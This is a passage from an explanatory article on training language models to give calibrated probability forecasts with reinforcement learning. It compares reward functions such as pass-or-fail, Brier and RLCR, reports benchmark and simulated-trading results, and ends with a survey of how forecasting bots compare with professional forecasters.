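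Dropping the division caused some outputs to mix English with Chinese or break down into gibberish. For longer runs, which added 100,000 questions generated by a language model, Turtel and colleagues deducted reward for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
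| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training cut the ECE by 30% to 40%, and the small trained models did at least as well as o1, a leading model of the time. Their lead over o1 in Brier score is weaker evidence than their improvement over the starting model. That lead was statistically significant only for the ReMax version, which had the advantage of combining seven forecasts. Market prices were far more accurate than any of the models.

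The experiment shows that a model can learn better-calibrated forecasts from yes-or-no outcomes. None of these runs used a pass-or-fail reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse that reward would have been.

### Why a less accurate forecaster can still make money

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. For each test question, the model bought one contract on whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced, paying the market price plus one cent for costs. The ReMax version made a profit of $52 on $433 of purchases, the version trained with modified GRPO made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39. Even the untrained model made a profit. The market prices nonetheless had a much better Brier score than any of the models.

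This is possible because a forecast affects the profit on a one-contract bet only by being above or below the price. Suppose an event has a 0.6 chance of happening and the contract costs 50 cents.

| Forecast | Trade | Average profit after costs | Added Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Buys "yes" | +9 cents | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | Buys "no" | −11 cents | 0.02 |
| 0.50 (copies the price) | None | 0 | 0.01 |

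A forecaster can make more money than others whose probabilities are more accurate, and the most accurate one may make nothing. Profit comes from information that the price lacks, and a badly overconfident forecaster can still have some of it. In the simulation, nearly all the profit came from contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the ReMax version's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A trader can also profit from a general bias in market prices without special knowledge of individual events.

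The amount staked also matters. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replays archived decisions from a trading system on Polymarket, keeping the forecasts and prices fixed and changing only the rule that decides which forecasts to bet on and how much to stake. The forecasts have the same Brier score under every rule, so any difference in return comes from that rule.

Simulated profits may not carry over to other markets or models. In *ForecastGym* (2026), four newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar staked when they held their contracts until the events resolved. These estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with a gain of 18 cents or more. When the models instead sold at the benchmark's next time point, they lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, and the loss was statistically significant for three of the four.

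### Correctness alone, or correctness and confidence

The most direct comparison of rewards comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Qwen3-8B gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was right. They trained it with three rewards:

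- 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The RLCR reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty. (They call this a Brier score, though higher is better.)
- The RLCR reward plus another point for a right answer.

After correctness-only training, the model's average RLCR score on 207 validation questions was below zero, so it would have scored better by stating a probability of 0 every time. A model can score below zero without being certain of every answer. If it is right 20% of the time and always states the same probability, its average score is below zero whenever that probability is above 40%.

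Chandak and colleagues conclude that rewarding accuracy alone hurts calibration. But in another test on their validation questions, the untrained model also scored below zero (−0.009), so a negative score after training doesn't by itself show that training made calibration worse. It does show that the correctness reward failed to fix the model's overconfidence. The other two rewards corrected it much better.

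RLCR improved both accuracy and calibration, but about 40% of the trained model's responses were "Unknown" with a probability near 0. On hard questions, RLCR rewards a guess with an honest probability barely more than it rewards giving up. If the guess has a 0.1 chance of being right, its average reward is only 0.01. Adding an extra point for correctness raises that average to 0.11 without changing the penalty for misstating the probability. The modified reward cut "Unknown" responses to about 4% and gave the highest accuracy, with a calibration-sensitive score about equal to RLCR's.

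The researchers used it for their final model, OpenForecaster-8B, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions scored by the ordinary Brier penalty. On 302 later questions, the model had a better RLCR score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two sets of exam-style questions, none of which it was trained on. But it got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1, with the average violation rising by 46% on one measure.

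### Learning from noisy outcomes

Chandak and colleagues preferred open-ended questions partly because a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning. With equal amounts of data, training on open-ended questions raised the RLCR score on such questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Yes-or-no training was still necessary for good results on yes-or-no questions.

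Such training can work well with little data. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news, using the log score as the reward and GRPO without the division. They tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site, and on 500 more generated questions.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
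|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat a model seven times its size, and combining several forecasts from the untrained model didn't come close to the same gain. But the untrained model was a poor starting point. Its Brier score was about the same as the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, and its log score was worse. Some of the improvement might come from learning how often such events happen in general. If a quarter of them do, always forecasting 25% gives a Brier score of 0.19. The study doesn't include such a baseline.

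Other developers have adopted the approach. Thinking Machines' tutorial *Forecasting with RL* trains a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 questions with a strictly proper reward, and most of the improvement comes from the first pass through the questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day and updates a model after the events resolve.

Training with a proper score can still fail. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. The training failed when they rewarded forecasts according to which team won. They blame the noise in single results and the damage training updates did to the model's written reasoning.

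If a team has a 0.7 chance of winning, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.01 less on average than an honest forecast of 0.7, but the difference varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.09. A training algorithm would need about 340 such games for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

Singh and colleagues scored each forecast against the share of past games won by teams in a similar situation, instead of against the result of a single game. If that share is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 always scores 0.01 better than a forecast of 0.8. They also kept the updates from changing the model's reasoning, either by having it forecast directly or by excluding the reasoning from the update. The model then matched the betting market's calibration. This method requires many comparable past cases, which are available for football but not for most political questions.

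### Paying for one sampled option

A forecaster eventually learns whether the event happened, which shows whether "yes" or "no" was correct. Many decisions reveal less. For example, an office that sends a letter to the wrong one of several departments learns that its choice was wrong, but not which department was right. The ordinary Brier score needs the result for every option, so it can't be calculated in that case.

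Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a reward that avoids this requirement, which they take from an open software project. The model gives each option a a probability pₐ and draws one option at random according to those probabilities. It then receives

cₐ − pₐ

where cₐ is 1 if the drawn option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right option that had a probability of 0.7 earns 0.3, and a wrong one with the same probability earns −0.7.

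To see where this leads, write ∇ for the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. A basic reinforcement update moves the parameters by the reward times ∇ ln pₐ. Since the model draws option a with probability pₐ, the average update is

Σ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇ ln pₐ

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so pₐ ∇ ln pₐ = ∇pₐ. The average update becomes

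Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

The last sum is the Brier penalty over all the options. The average update is therefore half a gradient-descent step on the Brier penalty, even though each draw reveals the result of only one option. Options that the model rarely draws still get their full weight on average, because the probability pₐ of drawing an option cancels the 1/pₐ from differentiating the logarithm.

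Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, s is the model's probability of "yes", and training adjusts the log-odds of s. The average update to the log-odds is 0.4s(1 − s) with a pass-or-fail reward and 2s(1 − s)(0.7 − s) with the sampled-option reward.

| Probability of "yes" | Push, pass-or-fail | Push, correctness minus probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | +0.08 | 0 |
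| 0.9 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

The pass-or-fail reward keeps pushing the forecast towards certainty, while the other reward pushes it towards 0.7 from either side. The two differ only in that the second subtracts the probability.

The result depends on the update treating the reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains pₐ. The average payment is (0.7 − s)(2s − 1), which is highest at s = 0.6. A forecaster who chose s to earn as much as possible would therefore report 60%, as would a training method that searched directly for the highest average reward. Unlike the Brier score, this payment is not a proper scoring rule, and the honest forecasts come from the algorithm treating the payment as fixed.

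Antunes and colleagues know the right option for every training example, so they train their own model by minimizing proper scoring rules directly instead of using this reward. This avoids the noise from sampling options. They expect a pass-or-fail reward to produce an overconfident model, but didn't train one to check.

### Where machine forecasters stand

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the near-tie applies only to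 the best bots. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark.

Leading models have generally had a lot of reinforcement training on problems with checkable answers, and this evidently doesn't prevent systems built on them from forecasting well. But the results are weak evidence about which reward works best, because model developers rarely publish their rewards and a bot also includes software that searches for news, combines several forecasts and adjusts the final number. In Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 bot developers after the autumn 2025 tournament, these design choices made a much larger difference than the choice among frontier models.

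*AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the practice that best separated the more successful prize winners from the others, with a correlation of 0.48. This suggests that some bots' uncapped forecasts were overconfident, although developers who add caps may also be more careful in other ways. A cap can make a bot's forecasts less risky without changing the model's training.
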